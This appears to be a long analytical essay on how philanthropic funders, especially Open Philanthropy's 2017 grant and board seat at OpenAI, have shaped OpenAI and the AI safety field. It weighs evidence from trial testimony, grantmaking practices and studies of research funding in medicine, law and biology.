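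However, Toner testified that the removal began with Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, who came to her with serious concerns, as Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) report in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. Sutskever had been weighing Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Toner described the cause as a pattern of behaviour, including problems with honesty, rather than any single act. But safety was part of the dispute. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the release of GPT-4 in India among the board's warning signs. It also reports that Altman misled another director about whether McCauley wanted to remove Toner, who had published a paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI's approach to safety.

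The testimony is more useful on how little directors knew. Toner learned from screenshots on Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and wasn't surprised, because the board was often poorly informed. Shivon Zilis, who was then a director and is close to Musk, also testified that the whole board had objected to not being told in advance. A donor who buys a board seat to influence safety decisions gets very little if the company makes those decisions without telling the board.

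The directors used their remaining power to dismiss the chief executive, but they couldn't make the staff accept the decision. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, had her own complaints about Altman, but testified that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board hadn't followed a process people could trust. Zilis recalled Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, describing his company as "below them, above them, around them". Toner and McCauley left the board as part of the settlement.

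One defence of the grant is that its critics are judging it with hindsight. During the crisis, prediction markets gave a real chance that Altman would stay away, and if he had, many critics would have called the board seat a triumph. This defence is partly fair, but keeping Altman out might not have reduced the risk either. The day after the dismissal, one supporter of the grant worried that Altman and Brockman would start a new lab that cared less about safety, or would return and remove the safety-minded directors from the board. They did return and remove those directors, but a new lab could have been worse.

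The trial didn't settle who was right about Altman. On May 18, 2026, the jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, so it didn't have to rule on his claims. Altman testified that he hadn't tried to deceive the board. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* describes how Musk's lawyers used the former directors' testimony to attack Altman's credibility. The lawyers' questions therefore concerned his honesty far more than what a safety-minded director had achieved.

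### The promise of 20% of compute

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote, over the next four years, 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning AI systems much smarter than people. Some of the grant's defenders considered this promise the best evidence that the grant had worked, and one argued that it alone suggested the grant had paid off.

The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it was for a fifth of OpenAI's compute in 2023, not a fifth of its future compute. If compute triples each year, roughly the rate at which OpenAI's spending on it has grown, that amount would be about 0.25% of OpenAI's compute four years later.

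OpenAI didn't keep even this promise for long. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team meant to use the compute, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and people familiar with it told Fortune that it never received the promised share.

It is hard to connect either OpenAI's promise of compute or its failure to keep that promise to the 2017 grant. Karnofsky had left two years before the announcement, and Sutskever and Leike had their own reasons to want the compute. A defender who gives Open Philanthropy some credit for the announcement should also accept that its influence was too weak to make OpenAI keep the promise.

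### What would have happened without the money

According to the account from the funder's side, which draws on messages from 2016 and a conversation with Karnofsky, OpenAI would almost certainly have started without the grant. This is plainly true, since OpenAI had started 15 months before the grant. But it doesn't answer the more serious criticism that the money helped OpenAI grow faster.

Without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money earlier and created its for-profit sooner, according to the account. The $20 million that Good Ventures paid in 2017 and 2018 covered about six months of OpenAI's average spending in those years. If nobody had replaced it and spending had stayed the same, the for-profit might have been created around the autumn of 2018 instead of March 2019. Dustin Moskovitz, whose money funded the grant, took a similar view in a 2023 forum comment reported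 by TechCrunch. He hoped that "we actually slowed acceleration by participating" and doubted that the grant had added to it.

OpenAI might not have progressed faster if it had set up a for-profit sooner. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, testified that on a visit to OpenAI he saw interesting work but nothing that suited Microsoft's commercial interests. If OpenAI had approached investors six months sooner, it would have had less to show them and might have raised less money. If so, the grant did speed OpenAI up, by giving it time to produce results before it had to seek investment.

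The account also suggests that the original donors might have given more. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, did cover salaries and operations when Musk stopped paying. But OpenAI tried to raise $100 million in 2018 and got just under $50 million, even with Good Ventures contributing, so other donors were not eager to take Good Ventures' place.

One critic of the funder's account compares AI research to drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a result impressive enough to attract huge investment. Every extra dollar then raises the chance of a breakthrough, even if that dollar doesn't fund the successful draw. With *n* draws, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The $133 million that OpenAI's nonprofit raised in total gives a 74% chance. Without the $30 million grant, the chance would have been 65%, so in this model the grant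 adds 9 percentage points. If OpenAI had really received $1 billion, the grant would have added almost nothing, because success would have been nearly certain without it.

The funder's side replies that labs don't depend on a single dramatic result. Investors often back a good story, a strong team and a series of smaller achievements, and OpenAI could have raised a smaller sum at a lower price. If so, the 9 points are far too high. The urn model still helps show why the denominator matters so much to the critics' case. The less money OpenAI could get elsewhere, the more influence the grant could buy, but also the more it could speed up the research that worried Open Philanthropy.

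### Payment in endorsement

The writer Ben Hoffman made a different objection soon after the grant. People had called the board seat surprisingly cheap, since the grant was only 3% of the money promised to OpenAI. Hoffman argued that if OpenAI gave up a seat for so little money, it must have been getting something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's endorsement. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Its size therefore signaled that OpenAI was a safety project, and a more important one than groups that worked only on safety. One such group, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had received $500,000 from Open Philanthropy the year before.

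The first step of this argument fails because it depends on the $1 billion that never arrived. A donation worth 35% of a year's spending is a meaningful sum, so there is no missing payment to explain. The funder's side also recalls Altman treating the seat as a friendly invitation, the kind young companies often extend to major backers.

Hoffman could still be right about the endorsement. Open Philanthropy listed legitimacy among its reasons for the grant. It wanted safety research to gain from OpenAI's prestige, but a public partnership can also lend the funder's prestige to OpenAI. Critics say Open Philanthropy's approval encouraged people worried about AI to take jobs at OpenAI, where many of them made its models more capable. They also say it let OpenAI present itself as safer than it was. Nobody has counted how many people joined because of the grant. Amodei and Christiano, the two most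 prominent examples, already worked there when Open Philanthropy made the grant.

Staff may matter more than the $30 million grant. One defender, who thinks the grant was probably the best Open Philanthropy ever made, guesses that people with such motives who worked at OpenAI made powerful AI arrive six months to three years sooner. They also think most of these people would have gone there anyway, and that their presence was probably good on balance because of the influence and safety work that came with it.

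A rough calculation shows how much depends on these guesses. Suppose each year of lost preparation raises the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, and the partnership lowered the risk by 0.05 points. The grant did more harm than good if it brought powerful AI forward by more than about 18 days. If the grant was responsible for 5% of the acceleration that this defender describes, it brought AI forward by between 9 and 55 days. That range includes the 18-day threshold, so the grant could have been good or bad overall. The first two numbers are illustrations, and nobody has measured the real ones.

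Karnofsky assessed the grant himself in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He agreed that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but he called it "highly debatable" that OpenAI was a negative force, and he thought a company built in its place would probably have cared less about the risks. He wanted people to judge the grant separately from OpenAI, since much of its purpose was to take part in early decisions. The transcript in circulation garbles the sentence in which he ranks the grant, but he seems to have placed it among Open Philanthropy's better ones. He knows more than anyone else about what he did on the board, but he has an obvious interest in the answer, and he gave it some months before the board crisis, which was the biggest test of the board's power.

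### How long the influence lasted

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million, more than Good Ventures did, and wanted much more in return. Under one 2017 plan, he would have named four of the for-profit's 12 directors, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would each have had one seat, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. When the others resisted, he withheld his donations. OpenAI found the money elsewhere, and he left the board in February 2018. Because he paid for a large part of the budget, withholding money was a strong threat, but he could use it only once and it didn't work.

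Open Philanthropy never made such a threat in public, and after 2019 it had nothing to withhold, because it had made its last payment. By then Microsoft had put in over 30 times as much as the whole grant. Karnofsky stayed on the board for about two more years, but the published terms gave Open Philanthropy no right to choose his successor, set no minimum for spending on safety and didn't guarantee that directors would hear about new products before the public did. Provisions for these might have made the influence last longer. In 2017, when OpenAI needed the money, Open Philanthropy was in a better position to ask for them than any donor has been since.

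The leverage argument could still be right if decisions from those early years kept shaping OpenAI after the people who made them left. The best candidate is the structure OpenAI adopted in 2019, which put the nonprofit's board in charge of the for-profit and so allowed four directors to dismiss Altman. OpenAI has since reorganised, but its lawyers told the jury that the nonprofit is still in control. If Karnofsky helped to secure that arrangement, it may matter more than anything else the grant achieved. But the founders might have chosen it anyway, in which case the grant bought about four years of access and little lasting influence.

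OpenAI's board still includes people who worry about catastrophe. Zico Kolter, an AI safety researcher who joined in 2024, testified that about 200 people at OpenAI work on safety and that he hadn't seen the company put profit first. In September 2026, Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and its Safety and Security Committee. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of catastrophic loss of control at 15% over the next three years and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, wasn't on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. Open Philanthropy had named him in its disclosures nine years earlier, but he already worked at OpenAI then, and there is no sign that any donor paid for his seat.

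## The argument that funders remake the field

Open Philanthropy covered about a third of OpenAI's costs in 2017, then lost most of its influence when much richer investors arrived. Most AI safety organisations have no such investors, and the same few donors have supported many of them year after year. Those donors' views could therefore spread through the field even without board seats.

People who believe funders have remade the field want different things. Some scholars want more attention for harms that AI already causes. Officials in the Trump administration want less regulation. Many critics inside the field share the funders' fears and want them to pay for bolder strategies, such as lobbying.

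### The academic critique

In 2024, Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the social effects of technology, and four colleagues published a study of how the AI safety community forms and sustains itself. According to Princeton CITP, the university technology policy centre where they worked, they examined four of the community's activities: forecasting, safety research, prize competitions, and community-building through web forums and career advice.

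Ahmed and colleagues concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", whose members share values and ways of deciding what is true. The groups grew up around effective altruism, the study of existential risk, and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. In the merged community, recruitment and research reinforce each other. The study opens with an imaginary student who joins a reading group, debates AI on forums and chooses a career to reduce AI risks. The student then takes a job building language models and reads safety papers posted on the same forums. Donors may have paid for the career advice, the forums and the papers, though no donor tells the student what to think.

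The study's evidence about money can support either side. Ahmed and colleagues describe how Bankman-Fried's Future Fund strengthened the community, but they add that the community was still thriving after the fund collapsed. Either less than a year of grants had a lasting effect, or the community's beliefs never depended on them. The study also doesn't examine other research communities, so it can't show that AI safety is more closed than economics or physics. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* later cited the study while making a stronger claim, that the community's culture drives much of today's research and policymaking. Members of the community work in companies, universities and policy groups, but nobody has counted the decisions they changed.

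Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for work on bias in AI, and others argue that money for AI safety draws attention away from present harms, such as discrimination by automated systems. Part of this dispute is about what "AI safety" covers. If it meant any research intended to prevent or reduce harm from AI, a study of biased hiring software would qualify. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that this definition conflicts with how AI safety researchers and organisations talk about their own work. In 2016, Open Philanthropy justified its programme by the need to "mitigate future potential risks". A dominant funder with that focus can decide in practice what belongs to the field, because other work has to find money elsewhere.

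Gebru's claim is right only if the money or attention would otherwise have gone to present harms. That is doubtful for the money, because Moskovitz and Tuna also give heavily to global health. If they had spent less on AI safety, they would more likely have bought malaria nets than audits of hiring software. The claim is more plausible for attention. A student who spends a doctorate on catastrophic risk can't spend the same years on discrimination, and reporters and legislators also have limited time. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on labs to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The letter gathered over 30,000 signatures and wide press coverage. Critics could reasonably see that coverage as space lost to other problems, though some of the reporters might not otherwise have written about AI at all that week.

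### The political critique

Weiss-Blatt, whose totals for the field include some double counting, also says that the "inflated ecosystem" of groups warning about AI is a "top down" movement rather than a grassroots one (reported in Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). Sacks goes further and says that "propaganda money" has reshaped the American debate, citing a survey in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States.

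Open Philanthropy replied that AI could speed up science and economic growth, that leaders across the political spectrum share its view of the risks, and that it funds "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage them. The reply answers the charge that Open Philanthropy is hostile to technology, but not that its money changed public opinion.

Sacks's survey figures don't establish that charge either. China and the United States differ in their press, politics and recent economic growth, any of which could affect how people feel about AI. To blame donors, Sacks would need to show that Americans worry more than people in similar countries where these donors spend little, or that worry rose when and where the money arrived.

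Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people fear cheating, bias and job losses, not the extinction that billionaires talk about. If so, groups that concentrate on catastrophe can't have manufactured most of the distrust. But Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. The funded groups have argued for years that AI could do this, so they may have helped to spread the idea.

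The poll came out while officials were attacking effective altruism. In September 2026, the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and a senior Pentagon official called the movement's ideology dangerous. Forlini reports that anti-AI sentiment seems to have grown during this campaign, which suggests that public worry doesn't depend much on effective altruism's reputation. However, Altman and Dario Amodei, who can get news coverage without charitable funding, had given loud warnings about AI that same month, and a single poll can't separate their effect from that of years of advocacy.

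### Complaints from inside the field

In June 2025, the director of a Washington advocacy group that had closed for lack of money published a census of the people who evaluate AI safety grants. It covered five funders: Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which relies largely on part-time evaluators. The director used LinkedIn profiles and staff biographies to judge who had political advocacy experience and who came from research. Anyone with both backgrounds counted as a fraction in each group.

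| Background | People | Counted as advocates | Counted as researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear advocacy experience | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Possible advocacy experience | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Minor political experience | 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Mainly research | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 31 | 5 | 19 |

This gives almost four researchers for every advocate. The fractions are arbitrary, but researchers outnumber advocates under other counts too. Counting the five possible advocates as full advocates lowers the ratio to 2.2 to 1, and counting only the clear cases raises it to 15 to 1. The director also estimated that US work on AI policy employed about three researchers for every advocate, and concluded that the funders were favouring people like themselves.

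There are other explanations for the similar ratios. Funders may recruit from the field as it already is, or may have good reasons to think research is more useful. US tax law also treats gifts to lobbying groups less favourably. Open Philanthropy mentioned this when it turned down the director's group, and said it also doubted the group's political skills. The director had an obvious interest in blaming the evaluators, although the census could still be accurate. The funders had begun to respond by then, with Open Philanthropy hiring a policy specialist in April 2025 and Longview advertising for one in June.

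Other insiders complain that the funders avoid lobbying and any direct attempt to stop AI companies. Some attribute this partly to the funders' ties to Anthropic. One of these critics found 158 grants from Coefficient Giving's main AI fund in its public database for 2025, only three of which seemed to be for policy work. The database is badly incomplete, so the true number may be higher, but the missing grants would have to be very different from the listed ones for policy to be a large share.

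Complaints about research have focused on interpretability. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in one branch of it "misguided" and attributed the surge to the views of Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers". Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article about how closely the field's members live, work and socialise, reports the remark. Anthropic also had its own reasons to study how its models work internally, so Hendrycks may be right that the subject is overrated but wrong about grantmakers' part in its popularity.

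Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, which disclosed this in the article. So depending on a donor doesn't always stop journalists, at least, from criticising the donor's circle.

### How a funder's view could spread

A funder can start to make a field more uniform through how it picks grants, even without giving orders. In Open Philanthropy's *GiveWell San Francisco Research Event June 6, 2017* (2017), Karnofsky describes a "50/40/10 rule" for programme officers, who lead the grantmaking in each subject. He and Tuna gave final approval to grants. Each officer was supposed to spend about half of the budget on grants that convinced both Karnofsky and Tuna, and another 40% on grants that the two could easily imagine being convinced by. The last 10% could go to grants that made no sense to them. The rule left some room for unusual ideas, but 90% of the budget depended on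 what two people found plausible.

LTFF averaged its evaluators' scores, which protects a fund from one person's enthusiasm but also favors work that nobody strongly dislikes. Evaluators scored proposals from −5 to +5, and at one point a proposal needed an average above 2.9. If two evaluators gave an unusual proposal 5 and a third gave it −2 because they thought it would do harm, it would average 2.67 and fail. A conventional proposal that got 3 from everyone would pass.

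A single adviser can have a large effect on which projects get funded. In the Future of Life Institute's 2015 programme, Dario Amodei sat on the review panel while advising Open Philanthropy. He argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second round, and 10 advanced. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) says that these probably wouldn't have advanced without him. Four of the 10 were among the programme's 37 grant winners. His influence had limits, since the panel rejected at least four of his other choices.

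Applicants also try to guess what funders will support. *Managing Funder-Grantee Dynamics Responsibly* (Levine, 2018) describes this from inside Open Philanthropy. When staff told a grantee that some activity would be good, the grantee would occasionally return with a major proposal for it, despite having good reasons to think the activity was a bad idea. Casual interest from staff could lead an applicant to do a great deal of planning. Open Philanthropy told its staff to say when a remark was off the cuff and required them to get approval before expressing "strong interest" in a project.

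These guesses could also mislead the funder. Suppose a programme officer mentions the same idea to five groups and three of them later propose it. The officer may think three groups of experts have independently reached the same conclusion, when all three heard it from the officer. The next round of grants would then favour the idea even more.

But applicants can adopt a funder's language without changing their work. After the 2015 programme, Open Philanthropy grew more concerned about researchers who described a project as AI safety and then did what they would have done anyway. Counting the proposals that use a funder's language would therefore exaggerate the funder's effect on research.

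Dependence on one donor makes both problems worse. In 2017, Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, warned that a funder that supplies too much of a group's budget must either give advice that may be "distortive", because no other funder balances it, or keep quiet and leave the group with "essentially no accountability". It was less comfortable with its share of its other AI grantees' budgets than with its share of OpenAI's.

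Grantees might keep criticism of a donor to themselves because the whole field would benefit from it, while they alone would risk losing funding. If a group with a $2 million budget thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose a donor's grant by criticising that donor in public, its expected loss is $140,000 if the donor supplies 70% of the budget and $40,000 if the donor supplies 20%. The practical difference is bigger, because a group that loses a fifth of its budget can usually carry on, while one that loses 70% may have to close.

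Levine confirms that Open Philanthropy got little pushback by default and worried that it was making mistakes that others could see. It asked directly for complaints and surveyed grantees anonymously. A former funder has pointed out that anonymity doesn't help much, since a specific criticism usually reveals who made it. Two scholars who published a critique of existential risk research said that people had discouraged them from publishing and that they worried about losing funding. A prominent effective altruist responded by offering money for more such critiques, which shows that some people in the movement wanted criticism, but the offer came after the two scholars had already taken the risk of publishing.

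The same silence occurs in education philanthropy, where even tough-minded friends soften what they tell a foundation. Education Next's *How Education Philanthropy Can Accidentally Promote Groupthink and Bandwagonism* calls the result an "amiable conspiracy of silence". Deference doesn't always come from fear, though. Some charity leaders follow a big funder's advice because its staff have seen many more projects than they have, which is sometimes a good reason.

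Hiring can make the resulting views last. A typical grantmaker in the census had done AI safety research and then worked for a small group in the effective altruism movement before evaluating grants. People also move the other way. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has hired former staff of Coefficient Giving and Longview, according to Transformer. A grantmaker who used to work for grantees knows who does good work and can judge them quickly. Alex Altair, a researcher who had recently been recruiting, told Transformer that vetting a stranger takes much more work than vetting someone he already knows. But the same grantmaker may judge outsiders by ideas they don't share.

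Conflict-of-interest rules don't prevent this. An LTFF manager described norms under which evaluators always step aside from decisions involving romantic partners, usually from those involving employers and housemates, and probably from those involving close friends. For other relationships, they normally just disclose the connection. These norms can stop people from doing favours for each other, but evaluators who learned the subject from the same teachers may still agree.

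### The funders on their own dominance

Open Philanthropy's large share of the field resulted partly from its strategy. In a talk published by Open Philanthropy (2018), Karnofsky said that, other things equal, the organization preferred causes where it was "one of the only funders" and could transform the field. If few other donors follow, a funder with this preference will dominate the fields it chooses.

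Open Philanthropy was open about wanting to shape research. Dewey (2017), then its programme officer for AI, told an audience of effective altruists that it planned to build fields of people working full time on the risks of advanced AI. Its interests were unusual and hard to explain, so it made "relationship-based grants", for which staff talked at length with professors and students about what they might work on. After one workshop, he was pleased that academics were working on problems near their old subjects in a way that was closer to what Open Philanthropy thought necessary.

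He also said Open Philanthropy would judge its progress by how the fields grew, since nobody can rerun the future to see which grants help. He admitted that growing them might be the wrong strategy. This is an honest answer to a hard problem, but it supports the critics' argument. A funder that measures success by growth will count each new researcher who shares its outlook as progress, whether or not the risk from AI falls.

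In its 2025 appeal for donors to correct its blind spots, Coefficient Giving admitted that it sometimes wished other funders had made different bets from its own. But it also offered to build custom portfolios for those donors and help them evaluate grants, and it was already advising more than 20 donors. A donor who follows this advice contributes money but not independent judgment. The appeal also pointed donors to Longview and the Tactical Opportunities Fund, which have their own staff. A new donor who wants to correct Coefficient Giving's mistakes should probably start with proposals it has turned down.

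The field has also influenced its funders. Karnofsky wrote in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* that he had changed his mind "fairly dramatically" about the importance of AI risk and about the ideas and people of effective altruism. He had been sceptical of both before he directed large sums towards them. Some of the funders' beliefs therefore came from people already in the field, so it is incomplete to say that donors impose their beliefs on independent researchers. Once he was convinced, though, his grants could give those people a big advantage over researchers who had failed to persuade him.

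### Agreement and its causes

Every funder has to turn some applicants down, so a rejection isn't evidence of bias. Government agencies and universities also reject most proposals, by standards that reflect somebody's opinion. The director who made the census wanted funders to score applications against published criteria. An LTFF manager replied that no functional fund has formal criteria, which is wrong, since several foundations publish theirs. But scoring this way would only make a funder's values easier to see, and a researcher with different values would still be rejected. Having more independent funders would help that researcher more.

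Agreement between a funder and its grantees may also come from selection. Suppose 100 people study AI risk and 30 of them share the funder's view. The funder supports those 30. Half of the other 70 can't find money and leave. The field now has 65 people, and the share who agree with the funder has risen from 30% to 46%, although nobody has changed their mind.

The funder could also be right. Nearly everyone with a grant from a cancer charity believes that smoking causes cancer, but that isn't a sign that the charity bought their opinion. Adelstein makes a similar point about AI, writing that rich people's belief in a risk "isn't an argument against it" and that AI developers see a chance of extinction too. The developers' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because many effective altruists went to work at the labs. Agreement from people with no connection to the movement or its donors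 would be stronger evidence.

Cancer research also has a long record of outsiders repeating its studies, which AI safety mostly lacks. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) checked ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. With so few papers, the true share that cite one could be as high as 28%, and Navaie classified the papers alone. Nine of the ten did discuss their limitations openly. Navaie didn't look at who paid for the work, so the findings can't link the lack of replication to donors. But when outsiders rarely test a field's results, agreement inside the field is weaker evidence that the results are correct.

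A critic who says that funders have remade the field therefore needs to show more than that funders and grantees agree:

- **Change.** Researchers took up topics or opinions because of the money and wouldn't have done so otherwise, or people with other views left because they couldn't find support.
- **Funders as the cause.** The labs, the news and the progress of AI itself would not have produced the same change. Sacks would have to show this about the public as well as about researchers.
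- **Loss.** The work or opinions that disappeared were worth having. For Gebru, this means work on present harms. For the insiders, it means lobbying or research that would have reduced the risk more than what the funders chose.

A critic can establish the first two points without establishing the third. For example, if a grant persuades a good computer scientist to leave advertising for AI safety, the funder has changed the field, but few people would call that a loss.

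## Whether funding changes what researchers study

Redirection and selection look the same afterwards, because both leave people working on AI safety with a funder's money. The best evidence on how often each happens comes from medicine and law, where economists could compare people who received a grant or took a course with similar people who never did or hadn't yet.

### The price of moving a scientist

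The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, mostly lets scientists propose their own projects. It also sets money aside for grant competitions on topics it chooses, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the Harvard economist Kyle Myers used these competitions to estimate what it costs to change the direction of a scientist's research, and concluded that even a small change takes a lot of money.

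*Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers 2019) compares applicants to NIH competitions that each offered about $2 million to $3 million. Some applicants with equally good proposals had different chances of winning because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget, so comparing them separates the effect of the grant from the quality of the scientist. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH had asked for, so the grants redirected research. But both effects faded after four to five years. NIH grants rarely run longer than that, so the scientists seem to have shifted their research for about as long as the money lasted.

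Myers estimated how much money it would take for scientists to change their research by looking at which grant competitions they entered. He knew how much each competition offered and how similar its topic was to each scientist's earlier work. If scientists skip a large grant slightly outside their subject but apply for a smaller one within it, the difference indicates how much money would make up for the disruption of changing topics. By this method, a scientist would want roughly $4 million to change their research by 30%, more than the NIH awards under any of its common grants. This estimate relies on a statistical model, so it is less certain than the comparison of winners and losers. Myers also found that changes of this size were common. Since the NIH rarely offers enough money to prompt one, scientists probably make many of them for their own reasons, such as a surprising result.

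Scientists also tended to apply for grants on topics close to their existing work. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity to the topic had roughly 100 times as much effect on whether a scientist applied as being at the 80th percentile. The amount of money offered mattered much less. A funder that announces a topic will therefore hear mostly from people who already work near it, and its grants will move the winners' research a little closer. However, Myers found that the scientists who pursued targeted grants were more productive, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

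### A course for judges

Donors can also change what people conclude without paying them to conclude it. From 1976 to 1998, the Manne Economics Institute gave US federal judges a two-week economics course and a free stay at a beachside hotel. Much of the money came from corporations and pro-business foundations. Henry Manne, who organised the course, recalled asking 11 large companies for $10,000 each and said all of them gave it. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended.

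Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, compared the change in each judge's decisions after the course with changes among colleagues who went in other years. The course usually had more applicants than places and took them in the order they applied, so the organisers couldn't pick sympathetic judges. Because courts assign cases largely at random, judges who had taken the course should have had similar cases to the others.

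| Outcome | Change after the course |
|---|---|
| Economics language in appeal court opinions | Up about 0.3 standard deviations |
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies | Up 16 to 17 percentage points |
| Convicted defendants sent to prison | Up about 6 percentage points |
| Length of sentence | Up about 20% |
| Conservative votes in cases unrelated to economics | No clear change |

The result on agencies is less secure than it looks because, in several versions of the analysis, judges' votes were already changing in the three years before they attended. Ash and colleagues show that this pattern disappears under some reasonable adjustments, but they can't rule out that some judges signed up because their views were already moving to the right. The design also can't measure long-run effects well, and it provides no evidence about judges who never attended.

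The most cautious estimate is that the course raised conservative votes in economic cases by 5 percentage points. Judges had voted conservatively in 46% of these cases before attending, so the increase was about 9% of the remaining 54%. Since 40% of appeal court judges attended, the course would have raised conservative voting across the courts by about 2 points. The total rise from the mid-1970s to the early 2000s was 20 points, so a popular course with a large effect on those who took it may explain a tenth of the shift. Critics who say donors have remade a whole field need to account for the part of the change that funding may not explain.

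The short course probably did so much, when NIH grants worth millions had only a temporary effect, because a judge can rule differently the following week, while a scientist who changes subject has to learn new methods and give up an advantage over rivals. The judges didn't depend on the donors for their salaries, so fear of losing money can't explain the results. Ash and colleagues think judges found economics persuasive partly because it was a rigorous subject taught by respected academics. The course invited both liberal and conservative economists, but the liberals mostly taught topics where their politics made little difference, such as supply and demand.

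### The Rockefeller Foundation and molecular biology

Neither study covers a field with one dominant donor. Basic biology was such a field before the Second World War, when the Rockefeller Foundation was its main funder, according to CSPO's *Science Spawned by Foundations*. From 1933 to 1951, the mathematician Warren Weaver ran the foundation's programme to apply the tools of physics and chemistry to living things. His staff looked for researchers whose work crossed disciplines and persuaded them to take up biology, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center, which keeps the foundation's records. In 1938, Weaver named the new field "molecular biology".

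Historians disagree about how far the Rockefeller Foundation redirected biology. García Deister (2011), in *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología*, reviews a dispute that began in 1982. Pnina Abir-Am argued that the foundation sped up the use of physical techniques in biology but did not create the discipline that emerged in the 1960s. By then, the war had brought in far more government money. Four other historians replied, including Edward Yoxen, who thought the foundation had organised its grants around chosen problems to change what counted as an explanation in biology.

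The two sides agreed that the foundation backed particular people rather than lines of research. Abir-Am seems to have shared this view with Yoxen and another critic, John Fuerst. Robert Kohler, who wrote a history of foundations and scientists, also thought Weaver's main aim was to help individuals who exemplified cross-disciplinary work. This would mean that the foundation mostly selected researchers, which is compatible with the archive's account, because a chemist already curious about living things may need only a little persuasion, as Myers' results would suggest.

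García Deister also criticises historians for often presenting the operon, a 1961 model of how bacteria switch genes on and off, as the answer to one of the fundamental problems the foundation had set out to solve. The foundation looks far-sighted in this account partly because the historians already know which discovery mattered. AI safety funders could easily get similar credit, since a goal as broad as "make AI systems controllable" will fit almost any later success.

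A later Rockefeller programme is a clearer example of redirection. In 1984, the foundation began funding rice genetics, and it persuaded some reluctant but well-qualified laboratories to take part. By 2000, more than 700 scientists had joined the programme, and rice had gone from a marginal plant in molecular biology to the main model for cereals. The Rockefeller Archive Center gives the foundation much of the credit. But the rice genome proved very useful for understanding the genomes of other cereals, so biologists might have taken up rice later even without the grants.

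### What the counts of AI researchers show

The best-known attempt to measure funders' reach in AI covers companies rather than charities. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) used the published CVs of computer science faculty at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto to record who had ever received a grant or award from any of 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

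| Faculty | Funding history known | Funded by a company | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 149 | 77 | 52% |
| Working on AI | 83 | 48 | 58% |
| At least one AI ethics paper since 2015 | 33 | 19 | 58% |

If student funding and past jobs are included, 32 of the 33 ethics authors had some financial link to the companies. Abdalla and Abdalla concluded that companies can influence what these academics work on, because people who need grants will adapt their research to win them. They didn't claim that the companies intended this.

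The table doesn't show that funding changed what researchers studied. Company funding was exactly as common among ethics authors as among AI faculty in general, so the companies may have been funding AI researchers whether or not they wrote about ethics. With the funding history of another 16 ethics authors unknown, the true share with company funding could be anywhere from 39% to 71%. The count also covers whole careers, so a professor might have won a Google award years after writing the ethics paper. It ends in April 2020, before chatbots changed both the companies and the research, and is now mainly of historical interest.

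Abdalla and Abdalla compare the technology companies with the tobacco industry, where the evidence is much better because lawsuits forced the release of internal documents. Industry lawyers refused to fund proposals acknowledging that nicotine is addictive. But even this is only evidence of selection, because it shows which researchers the industry turned away and not how many others changed their plans to get its money.

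Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how separate the AI safety and AI ethics communities are in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They searched the proceedings of 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025 and found 6,442 relevant papers, which they sorted by keyword into 2,874 on safety, 2,959 on ethics and 609 that mixed the two. In their network of co-authors, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. When they paired each safety researcher with each ethics researcher, 16.9% of the pairs were within five steps of each other in the network, compared with an expected 21.5% if the safety and ethics labels were random.

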